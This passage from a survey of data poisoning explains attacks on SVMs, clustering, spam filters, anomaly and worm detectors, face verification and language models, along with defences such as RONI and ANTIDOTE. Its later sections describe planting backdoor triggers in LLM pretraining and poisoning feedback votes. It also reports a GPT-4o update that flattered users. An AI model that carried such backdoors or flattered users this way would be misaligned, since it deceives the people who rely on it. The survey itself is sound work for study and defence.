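K measures how similar two records are, b is a constant, and αᵢ is the weight of training record i. The weight is zero for records outside the margin on the correct side of the boundary, between zero and a maximum C for those on the edge of the margin, and C for those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A record with a false label that lies far inside the other class's region therefore gets the maximum weight.

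The attack begins when the opponent copies an item from one class, gives it the other label and adds it to the training data. To find the gradient, Biggio and his co-authors rely on two conditions: records on the edge of the margin must stay there after retraining, and the weights of the two classes must still balance. These conditions give a set of linear equations that can be solved for the change in b and in each weight. The equations hold only as long as no record switches between the three groups, so the copy has to move in many tiny steps. If it starts too close to the region of the class whose label it carries, its weight may drop to zero, and the attack stalls.

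Capping a record's weight at C does not by itself limit the damage. When K is a simple product of features, as it is for a straight boundary, a record's influence also grows with its distance, as it did in the average. Biggio and his co-authors had to confine their inserted records to a fixed range, because otherwise the error could keep rising as a record moved further away.

They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using three pairs of digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each image has 784 pixels, each treated as a feature. They trained on 100 images, used 500 to guide the attack, and measured the error on about 2,000 further images of each digit. In the runs they show, the error was between 2 and 5 per cent before the attack, and a single inserted image raised it to between 15 and 20 per cent. Much of this increase came from the optimisation, since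 mislabelling one image without it did considerably less harm. As the optimisation gradually changed the images, the foot of a 7 labelled 1 straightened out, and a 4 labelled 0 acquired a ring of noise around it.

When they inserted more images and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the poisoning rate, but it varied a great deal between runs. They attribute the variation to the small data sets. The small training set probably also helped the attack, because many different boundaries can fit 100 images with 784 features each. The experiment does not show that one record could have the same effect at a bank with millions of records.

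Biggio and his co-authors also gave the opponent two large advantages. The opponent knew the training data exactly, which they call generally unrealistic, though a similar set of records might serve as a substitute. The opponent also chose the label of the inserted image, whereas a spammer can send any message but the recipients decide whether it counts as spam. The method finds the best feature values, and the attacker must then produce a real object that has them. This is simple for an image, because the features are the pixels, but someone attacking a fraud detector would have to find a purchase that produces the required numbers.

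### Choosing where the errors fall

Biggio and his co-authors wanted to cause as many errors as possible, but a smuggler or money launderer usually only wants the system to accept one kind of record. In *Subverting prediction in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) had already shown that a few carefully chosen training records easily subvert both support vector machines and decision trees. They also found that an opponent can infer from the properties of an inserted record which region the predictor will get wrong, and so can force the errors they want.

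A decision tree classifies a record using a sequence of questions about its features. Training first chooses the question that best separates the labels, then repeats the process within each branch. Suppose a bank's tree could start with either "Is the payment over £500?" or "Was it made at night?", and a yes to either predicts fraud. On the clean data, the amount question misclassifies 10 payments and the time question misclassifies 11, so the tree starts with the amount question. An opponent then adds two daytime payments over £500 that the bank records as legitimate. The amount question misclassifies both and the time question classifies both correctly, so the error counts become 12 and 11, and the tree starts with the time question instead.

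Large frauds made during the day can now pass, unless a later question catches them. The opponent could have predicted this, because the inserted payments were also large and made during the day. Real algorithms usually score questions with a finer measure than the number of errors, but inserted records can still change which question is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. An average shifts a little with every added record, whereas a tree may not change at all until one more record changes the chosen question, and then everything below that question may change too.

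This line of work began with Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, which presents such attacks as a way to protect privacy and civil liberties and to test whether surveillance works. Dutrisac observed that earlier methods of resisting surveillance dealt with data collection or the action taken afterwards, and neglected the analysis in between. His attacks on classification, clustering and association rules (rules about which things tend to occur together) worked surprisingly well.

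### Changing only the labels

In label flipping, the opponent changes some of the training records' labels but leaves their features alone. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, describe two ways this could happen, besides false votes on spam. PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files, asked users to confirm its decisions on the files they submitted, and could then train on their answers. The second involves websites that pay workers to run spam campaigns on social networks. Researchers take training data from these sites to detect such campaigns, so the sites' administrators can pollute the data.

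The opponent's problem has the same two levels as before. The opponent replaces the true labels y with false labels z, changing at most L of them, so that a classifier trained on z performs as badly as possible when judged against y. Each label either changes or does not, so the opponent cannot adjust it in small steps. The problem is NP-hard, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

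Xiao and colleagues use four approximate methods. One lets the labels take intermediate values, so that gradients work again. Another builds groups of labels that do more harm together than separately. A third, alfa, comes from earlier work by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert. It looks for false labels that the original classifier would get badly wrong but that a new classifier could fit well. This pulls the boundary away from its proper place while leaving data that the learner can still fit.

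In the fraud example, the effect of relabeling depends on which labels the opponent changes. If they pick ten of the bank's 100 frauds at random and relabel them as ordinary, the fraud average will stay near 10. If they relabel the ten with the lowest scores, the average of the remaining 90 rises to about 10.5 and the threshold to 5.25. Inserting ten payments raised the threshold much further, to 7.3, because relabeling cannot create a record with a score of 60.

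Xiao and colleagues cite a proof from learning theory that, whatever the algorithm, an opponent who controls a share η of the labels can force an error of at least 2η in the worst case. For example, if two possible rules disagree about 10 per cent of records, the opponent can flip the labels on half of those records, or 5 per cent of the total, so that the data support both rules equally. A learner that picks the wrong rule will then misclassify the whole 10 per cent, twice the share of labels the opponent flipped.

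In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues assume that the opponent knows the system and all its training data, and that every label is equally hard to change. They chose these assumptions to measure the greatest damage that flipping labels could do. The second assumption is doubtful for a bank, where a customer can easily leave a small false charge undisputed but will complain about a large one.

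### Building bridges between clusters

Clustering algorithms group records without labels, so an opponent does not have to consider who assigns them. The algorithms also have no separate stage in which a finished model is applied to new records. They form the groups from the same data that the opponent manipulates.

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, argue that opponents who try to look normal tend to form a small cluster on the fringe of a large normal one, and that many common algorithms cannot tell the two apart. They also showed that adding a few chosen records easily subverts more sophisticated algorithms. Skillicorn gives the example of Expectation-Maximisation, which models the data as a mixture of overlapping groups and can miss the outlying ones when a few records are added.

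One of their attacks places records in the gap between two clusters so that the algorithm merges them. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, studied this in detail for single-linkage clustering, which had often appeared in security work. The algorithm begins with each record in its own cluster and keeps joining the two closest clusters. It defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their nearest members. The analyst then picks a distance at which to stop joining.

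Suppose six records have the values 0, 1, 5, 11, 12 and 13, and the clustering stops joining at a distance of 5. This gives two clusters, {0, 1, 5} and {11, 12, 13}, because the gap between them is 6. One inserted record at 8 bridges that gap with two steps of 3, which merges everything into a single cluster. The analyst must then either accept the merged cluster or stop at a distance below 3, which would separate the two groups but also cut 5 off from 0 and 1.

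To find good bridges, Biggio and colleagues considered only the gaps between neighbouring clusters, and added one record at a time where they expected it to do the most harm. They measured harm by counting the pairs of records that were together in the original clustering and apart in the new one, or the reverse. After each insertion, they used the number of clusters that brought the result closest to the original. A real analyst could not do this without knowing the original result, so the experiments should understate the damage.

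They ran the attack five times on each of three data sets. The table shows how many final clusters contained parts of the most fragmented original cluster, averaged over the five runs. A value of 1 means no original cluster broke up.

| Data | Original records | Inserted records | Random insertions | Most damaging bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two curved bands | 80 | 20 | 1.15 | 3.85 |
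| Malware, described by six features of its web traffic | 475 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 10 | 1.00 | 34.0 |

Random records achieved nothing against the malware and the digits, because the algorithm put each one in a cluster of its own. But about two well-chosen images were enough to increase the number of digit clusters from three to 100, the most that the experiment allowed. These first images looked like a cross between two digits. The many features of an image make a random record easy to isolate, but they did not protect the system from a deliberate one. An analyst would have faced a hundred fragments, nearly all of which contained images of only one digit.

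Biggio and colleagues also tried to hide records instead of disrupting the clusters. They moved each of 100 images of the digit 3 part of the way towards its most similar 6. At a moderate distance, the 3s joined the cluster of 6s while still looking much like 3s. When the images were moved further, some separated from the 6s again, because the larger changes removed a bridge that a few altered images had formed between the others and the 6s. Biggio and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a cleverer opponent could alter just enough records to build the bridge and leave the rest unchanged.

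The opponent in these experiments knew everything about the system, and the malware test used a simplified version of a real system. Single-linkage clustering is also an easy target because it measures the distance between clusters only by their nearest members. Biggio and colleagues thought methods based on averages, such as k-means, might be harder to poison. In k-means, the analyst fixes the number of clusters and the algorithm assigns each record to the nearest cluster average. With two clusters, the record at 8 in the example would join {11, 12, 13} and move that cluster's average from 12 to 11, but the two groups would stay separate.

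Later work suggests this protection is limited. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* proves that, in k-means, altering one record near the border between clusters can put several untouched records in the wrong cluster. The attack in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) does not require the attacker to know the clustering algorithm. It uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many small alterations to existing records and improves on the most harmful ones over successive generations.

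### Neural networks

Neural networks pass a record through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between those units. The two-level problem stays the same, but the gradient is much harder to calculate. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it soon becomes impractical. The result of training also depends on the random starting values and the order of the records, so the opponent may optimise the poison against a different network from the one the operator ends up with.

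Early attempts at indiscriminate poisoning had little effect. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that attacks by Muñoz-González and colleagues reduced the accuracy of neural networks by less than 1 per cent. This result is not directly comparable with that of the support vector machine that lost more than ten percentage points to one image, because that machine had only 100 training images.

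*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) approaches the problem from the other end. The opponent first picks a bad model, then looks for poisoned records that would make training settle on it. Training settles where the pulls of all the records cancel out, so the poisoned records have to satisfy

(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) ≈ 0

Here μ is the clean data, ν is the poisoned data, g is the average gradient over each dataset at the chosen model, and λ is now the share of the whole training set that is poisoned. The fraud example follows this rule. At the poisoned average of about 14.5, each of the ten inserted payments pulls upwards by 45.5, and each of the 100 original payments pulls downwards by 4.5 on average. The two totals are equal.

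The equation also explains why small amounts of poison have limited effect. If an opponent adds three records for every 100 clean ones, the average pull of the poisoned records has to be about 33 times as strong as that of the clean records, and in exactly the opposite direction. If the poisoned records also have to stay within a plausible range of values, there may be no set that produces a really bad model. The 2020 work on gradient shaping predicts that indiscriminate attacks will generally show this pattern of large, opposing gradients, which a defender can look for.

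The newest experiments are small. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) attacks networks that learn the MNIST digits. In one test, the attacker only chose which examples the network saw first, leaving the images and labels unchanged. By the fourth pass through the data, every ordering tested gave lower accuracy than normal training, although the network kept learning. Another test added images designed to produce harmful gradients. In most of the conditions aimed at a single class, accuracy began near 85 per cent, and some of the accuracy losses were still substantial after five passes. But two conditions, including the one covering all classes, improved sharply at the third pass and finished close to normal accuracy. Five passes is a short training run, so the remaining losses might also have shrunk with more training.

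Even a successful attack of this kind has a practical weakness, because it lowers overall accuracy and an operator with trustworthy test data can measure the drop. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoors, which respond only to a chosen trigger and can leave accuracy on clean data high.

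## Systems that keep retraining on what they observe

Most operators of fraud detectors, spam filters and intrusion detectors retrain their models to keep up with changes in normal behaviour. They do this every month, every week or even after every new record, using the data that has arrived since the last training. The system's own decisions then affect what it learns next. For example, if a bank labels every undisputed payment as legitimate, its detector learns what is normal mainly from payments it has already let through.

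A fraudster can therefore poison the bank's records with small payments on stolen cards, then make slightly larger ones after each retraining. He keeps each payment below the amount the current detector would block, so none looks extreme when he makes it.

Huang and colleagues call retraining perhaps the most desirable but least understood part of learning against opponents. It can help the operator by making an opponent's knowledge of the old model out of date. But the old model usually selects or labels some of the new model's training data, and it influences what people notice. People mark advertisements they find in the inbox as spam, but few search the spam folder for legitimate mail, so legitimate mail that the filter wrongly labeled as spam tends to keep that label in the training data.

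### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much effort a step-by-step attack takes against a simple anomaly detector. The detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It stores the average of the n points it has learned from, and accepts a new point as normal if it lies within a sphere of radius r centred on that average. It then updates the average with each point it accepts. The opponent wants to move the sphere far enough to include an attack that lies outside it. If the attack is 4r from the centre, the centre has to move a distance D of 3r.

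The opponent does best to put each new point on the edge of the sphere, directly between the centre and the attack. The detector would reject a point further out, and a point closer in would move the centre less. Each inserted point is therefore a distance r from the current centre, and moves the centre by r divided by the number of points in the average.

If the detector keeps every point, the first insertion moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m insertions the total is

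r [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≈ r ln(1 + m/n)

Setting this equal to D gives the number of points the opponent needs:

m ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1)

The effort an opponent needs to shift the average grows exponentially with the distance, because the opponent's earlier points stay in the average and make it harder to move. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph first obtained this result in 2006. Stored points also reduce the effect of new honest points, so once the detector has stored a million points, it hardly responds to a real change in how people use the server.

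Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that forget. In the simplest version, each accepted point x has a fixed weight of 1/n, so the centre c moves to

c + (x − c)/n

Each inserted point now moves the centre by r/n, no matter how many came before it, and the opponent needs only

m = nD/r

With n = 1,000 and D = 3r, the opponent needs about 19,000 points against a detector that keeps all its data and 3,000 against one that discards old points. The table gives the number of points needed for other distances when n = 1,000 and every new point comes from the opponent.

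| Distance to move the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if each new point has weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5r | 649 | 500 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A long memory adds much protection only against attacks that start far outside the sphere. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, and all of them lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary. At that distance, with n = 1,000, the opponent would have to insert about 197 points against a detector that kept everything, compared with 180 against one that did not.

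Choosing more carefully which points to forget does not solve the problem. An opponent can still move the centre steadily if the system drops the oldest point or a random one. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored point most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve the variety of the data. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of insertions, and with many features it moved faster than under the simple fixed-weight rule. In their attack on real web requests, with 250 stored points, the opponent never needed to insert more than about 35 per cent of that number.

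Retraining in batches slows an opponent down in a different way. Every point accepted in one batch lies within r of the old centre, so the new average cannot be more than r from that centre, however many points the opponent sends. Moving the centre by 3r would take more than three retrainings, but an opponent with no deadline can wait for them.

### The pull of honest traffic

These calculations assume that all new data come from the opponent. On a busy server, honest requests keep arriving around the original centre and pull the average back. Suppose that the opponent supplies a share ν of the new points. On average, each new point moves the centre forward by νr/n because of the opponent and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of everyone else, where D is the distance it has already moved. The centre stops when the two balance, at

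D = rν/(1 − ν)

An opponent with 5 per cent of the traffic can therefore move the centre by at most about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. The opponent would need to supply half of all new points to move it by r, and three quarters to move it by 3r. This guarantee, for a detector that forgets old points, is much stronger than the exponential one.

Kloft and Laskov used the formula to calculate the share of traffic an opponent would need to control for each of the 20 attacks. Their data were 2,950 ordinary requests recorded at a German research institute and attacks generated with Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The required shares ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. In a simulation, the attack with the highest requirement failed when the opponent controlled 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent, close to the predicted 15.2 per cent.

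Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic would be extremely expensive on a prominent site. The protection is weak on a small site. To supply 5.5 per cent of the traffic, an attacker needs only 58 extra requests a day on a site with 1,000 honest requests, but about 580,000 on a site with ten million.

The guarantee also requires the detector to keep accepting honest points. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the sphere, and once the detector rejects them, they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov suggest monitoring the false-alarm rate. If it rises above a set limit, the operator switches off learning and restores an earlier version of the model. In their data, a limit of 0.5 per cent was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. It only slightly weakens the guarantee, since an opponent with 5 per cent of the traffic could move the centre by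 at most 0.058r instead of 0.053r.

To enforce the limit, the operator has to know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov propose holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. This delay makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

### A spam filter that learns from spam

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its members received. The opponent could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers. The opponent's messages were always labelled as spam for training, which is realistic because they were spam.

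SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 and 1:

N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are how many of each contain the word. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. To judge a message, it combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words. It labels the message legitimate if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

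An opponent can most easily manipulate the scores of rare words. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a surname appears in two legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If the opponent sends 101 messages that each include the surname, the score rises to 0.98. The same attack on a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages would only raise its score from 0.33 to 0.35. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in tomorrow's mail, but most messages contain several rare words, and an opponent who sends a whole dictionary raises the scores of nearly all those words.

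Nelson and colleagues tested this dictionary attack on a public collection of emails based on messages from the energy company Enron. They compared a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words with the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack emails containing the Usenet list made up 1 per cent of the training data, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

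The attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the attack messages were very long. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86 per cent of the words in the poisoned data. A provider that limited the length of messages used for training would force the opponent to send many more messages.

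They also tested a focused attack, in which the opponent tries to block one particular message. For example, a contractor might send the victim spam full of a rival's company name, products and employees, so that the filter discards the rival's bid. The opponent sent 300 messages to a victim with 5,000 messages in their training data. When the opponent correctly guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32 per cent. The tests used only 20 target messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

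The main defence they proposed is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before using a new message for training, the operator trains one small filter without it and another with it, and compares their accuracy on messages with known labels. If adding the message causes many more errors, the operator leaves it out. Nelson and colleagues trained on 20 messages at a time, tested on 50, and averaged over five samples. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for any ordinary spam message. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

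RONI did not stop the focused attack, because the attack's messages damage the classification of one future email that is not among the operator's test messages. The filter would still hide the rival's bid, even though accuracy on all other mail looked fine.

The defence also made the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues report that a filter trained on 1,000 unscreened messages correctly classified 98 per cent of legitimate mail and 80 per cent of spam. After RONI screened the training data, the figures were 95 and 87 per cent. Many users would rather receive the extra spam than have more legitimate mail misclassified.

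Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which resets the two thresholds after each retraining. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so it might leave their order unchanged. This stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages were only 1 per cent of the mail, the filter labelled nearly all spam "unsure", so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

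### Worm detectors that pick their own evidence

Computer worms spread too quickly for people to write a description of each one, so researchers built systems that learn to recognise them automatically. These systems pick out suspicious traffic and then look for patterns in it, called signatures, that a firewall can use to block matching traffic. An opponent who can get chosen traffic flagged as suspicious can influence the signatures.

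Autograph, one of these systems, looks for machines that scan the network, as infected machines do when they search for new victims, and derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described what they called an allergy attack. The opponent's machine scans the network so that Autograph treats it as infected, then sends packets that imitate ordinary visits to a service. Autograph learns to block those visits, and honest users lose access to the service.

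James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song attacked another system, Polygraph, in the same year. One of Polygraph's methods finds features that all the suspicious samples share and blocks traffic that contains every one of them. In their red herring attack, the worm carries unnecessary features while Polygraph is learning. Suppose the worm needs features A and B but also carries X and Y. Polygraph learns to block traffic that contains all four, so the worm can then drop X and avoid being blocked while still working.

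Newsome and his co-authors described a different attack on Polygraph's other method, which scores features much as a spam filter scores words. The worm includes features common in ordinary traffic, so Polygraph starts to block ordinary traffic that contains them. Nelson and colleagues criticise this part of the work for not including a test on a real system, and they ran their own experiments on SpamBayes partly to provide one.

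In the red herring attack, every planted sample is a real worm, so an operator who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, just as the bank in the earlier example would have found ten genuine frauds. The attack works because Polygraph assumes that a feature present in all its samples is necessary to the worm.

### Network traffic and ANTIDOTE

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector for denial-of-service attacks, in which an opponent floods a victim with data. The detector monitors internet backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. It considers all the links together because an individual flood is hard to spot among the heavy traffic on a single link.

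It uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for instance between day and night. On the Abilene network, a research backbone in the United States, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector splits the traffic measurements at each moment, y, into a part that these directions explain and a remainder:

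y = y_normal + y_residual

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of y_residual exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, the operator retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the old detector had flagged.

Before sending a flood between two points on the network, the opponent adds extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so one of the four directions turns towards the route. When the flood arrives, more of it falls into the part that the detector treats as normal.

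Adding chaff at random moments works, but an opponent who can see the current traffic on one link can increase the variation more by adding chaff only when the link is busier than average, and adding more the busier it gets. Huang and colleagues report that this method raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67 to 28 per cent when chaff increased average traffic on the links by 10 per cent. The opponent did not need to delay or delete anyone else's traffic.

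That attack took place within one week, but an opponent can also start with a little chaff and add more every week. Each week's detector has already adjusted to the previous week's chaff, so it removes less of the new chaff before the next retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues, who call this method Boiling Frog poisoning, tested weekly increases of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent. The chaff doubles in five weeks at 15 per cent and in about 70 weeks at 1 per cent. The two faster schedules substantially increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

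ANTIDOTE, a replacement for this detector, measures variation differently. Ordinary principal component analysis uses variance, which a few extreme values can dominate because it is based on squared distances. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median. Suppose five measurements lie 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units from the median, and the opponent adds one that is 50 units away. If the median hardly moves, the average squared distance rises from 11 to about 426, while the middle distance rises from 3 to 3.5. ANTIDOTE's alarm threshold also allows for extreme values being more common in real traffic than the original method assumed.

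Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate amounts of chaff made the original detector perform like one that guessed at random. ANTIDOTE let far fewer attacks through and was almost as accurate as the original on clean data. This is encouraging because robust methods often lose some accuracy when nobody is attacking. But the chaff in these experiments was designed to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. An opponent who knew about ANTIDOTE could try to shift the median deviation instead, for example by adding smaller amounts of chaff over much more of the week.

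### Replacing a face

The face verification system that Roli and colleagues attacked discards old data much sooner. Each user's template starts as the average of five enrolment images. After that, it is the average of the latest five images that passed a threshold for learning, which is stricter than the threshold for granting access.

An opponent who started with only a photograph of the victim needed about 14 submissions to replace the template, but had a high chance of getting in after about half of them. An opponent who knew the stored template needed fewer submissions. These results are for a single pair of faces, and other pairs may be easier or harder.

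The stricter threshold for learning makes each step smaller, just as a smaller radius r does for the anomaly detector. But each accepted image still makes up a fifth of the template. The account also receives few other images, because only the victim should be submitting them. If the victim does not log in during the attack, the opponent supplies all the new data. The limit that protects a busy web server then gives no protection, even if the face system as a whole has millions of users.

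A system could limit how many times a day it updates a template, or keep the original enrolment images and compare new ones with those as well. Either measure would also make it slower to adapt when a user ages or grows a beard, which is the reason for updating the template.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting their own spam as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this with huge quantities of email. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that opponents use poisoning against a major service, but it is Google's own account and doesn't show how much the attempts harmed the filter.

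The other famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and said that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

The public record does not show whether Tay, the Microsoft chatbot often cited as an example of data poisoning, was actually poisoned. Microsoft did not publish a technical account of how Tay learned from its conversations. Some of the offensive posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat what they wrote, which a program can do without learning anything from the text.

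### Feedback on language models

Developers of language models collect votes too. They can ask users to mark answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and then train the model to produce more of the answers that people liked. This can go wrong even if nobody is trying to cause harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' votes, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

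An opponent can use the same votes to manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Almog Hilel and three colleagues, describes one method. The opponent asks the model to choose at random between two answers, one of which is false or harmful, and votes for that one when it appears. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to give that answer to other people, who never see the original request. In the paper's experiments, the method could insert made-up facts and fake financial news, and make the model write code with security flaws.

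One user could have this effect on a popular chatbot with millions of users because, as with the rare surname in SpamBayes, the effect depends on how many other records bear on the same point. Very few honest users will vote on answers about a company that does not exist, so the opponent's votes face little opposition. False claims about a well-known subject should be harder to insert, since many more people will ask about it and mark wrong answers down.

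The researchers did the training themselves, so the experiments do not show how well the attack would work against a commercial developer that screens votes, limits the number per account, or mixes them with ratings from its own staff. A limit per account would make the attack harder, but an opponent could open more accounts, as spammers do to vote on their own mail.

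## Hidden triggers and errors confined to chosen subjects

A chatbot that learned a made-up fact from a few planted votes would still answer almost every other question as before. Some opponents deliberately limit their effect on a model in this way. They can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in a picture. They can also make the model wrong about one subject, such as a vaccine or a rival's product, without using a trigger. In both cases, tests on ordinary data are unlikely to reveal the problem.

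### Why a rare feature is cheap to learn

Suppose the bank's fraud detector adds up a weight for each feature of a payment and turns the total, s, into a probability of fraud, 1/(1 + e^−s). An opponent uses their own cards to make m suspicious-looking payments, each with a total of 3 (a 95 per cent probability of fraud) and the same odd word in its reference field. When the bank rings to check, the opponent confirms the payments, so the bank records them as legitimate.

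At the next retraining the word gets a weight of its own, w. Assume that the other weights stay the same, that training uses the usual logarithmic penalty for wrong answers, and that the penalty for complexity is w². The best value of w then satisfies

m / (1 + e^−(3 + w)) + 2w = 0

The first term comes from the planted payments, which push the weight down, and the second comes from the complexity penalty, which pulls it back towards zero. None of the honest payments contains the word, so changing w does not affect the detector's errors on them, and they do not appear in the equation.

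With five planted payments, the word lowers the estimated probability of fraud from 95 to 75 per cent. With 20 it falls to 36 per cent, and with 100 to 10 per cent. These figures are the same whether the bank has ten thousand honest payments or ten million. A thief who knows the word can add it to real frauds, and the bank will not find the problem in testing because its test data do not contain the word either.

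A neural network uses the same parameters to process the trigger and everything else, rather than a separate weight for each odd phrase, so training on clean records can disturb what it learned from poisoned ones. The equation therefore suggests why the number of poisoned records might matter more than their share of the data, but only experiments can show whether this holds for a language model.

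Researchers first planted backdoors in deep networks that classify images. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 study by Tianyu Gu and colleagues. Gu's team added digital stickers to some stop signs in the training images and gave those images false labels. The resulting network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassified the ones with stickers.

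Anyone inspecting those images could have spotted the false labels. In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues avoided this weakness with clean-label poisoning, in which every label looks correct to a person. They altered a picture too slightly to change how a person would label it, but enough that the network represented it internally much like a second picture. After training on the altered picture, the network gave the second one the wrong label. The attack needed no trigger and affected only the picture the opponent had chosen.

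Language models learn from text without separate labels. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A planted document therefore contains both the trigger and the response the attacker wants to follow it.

### Percentages and counts

Early work on poisoned pretraining data let the opponent control a fixed percentage of the text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which the opponent wrote 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens. In one attack, a trigger made the model produce gibberish. Even after the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, up to 100 per cent of its answers to prompts with the trigger were gibberish. Without the trigger, its answers were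 no more garbled than an unpoisoned model's. The attack still clearly worked when the researchers cut the poisoning rate to 0.001 per cent.

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

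The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations, 72 in total. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a typical token. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse.

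With 100 documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

That is about 0.00016 per cent of the largest training set. The table shows how many documents an attack on each model would have needed if success had required the same percentage as for the smallest model.

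| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

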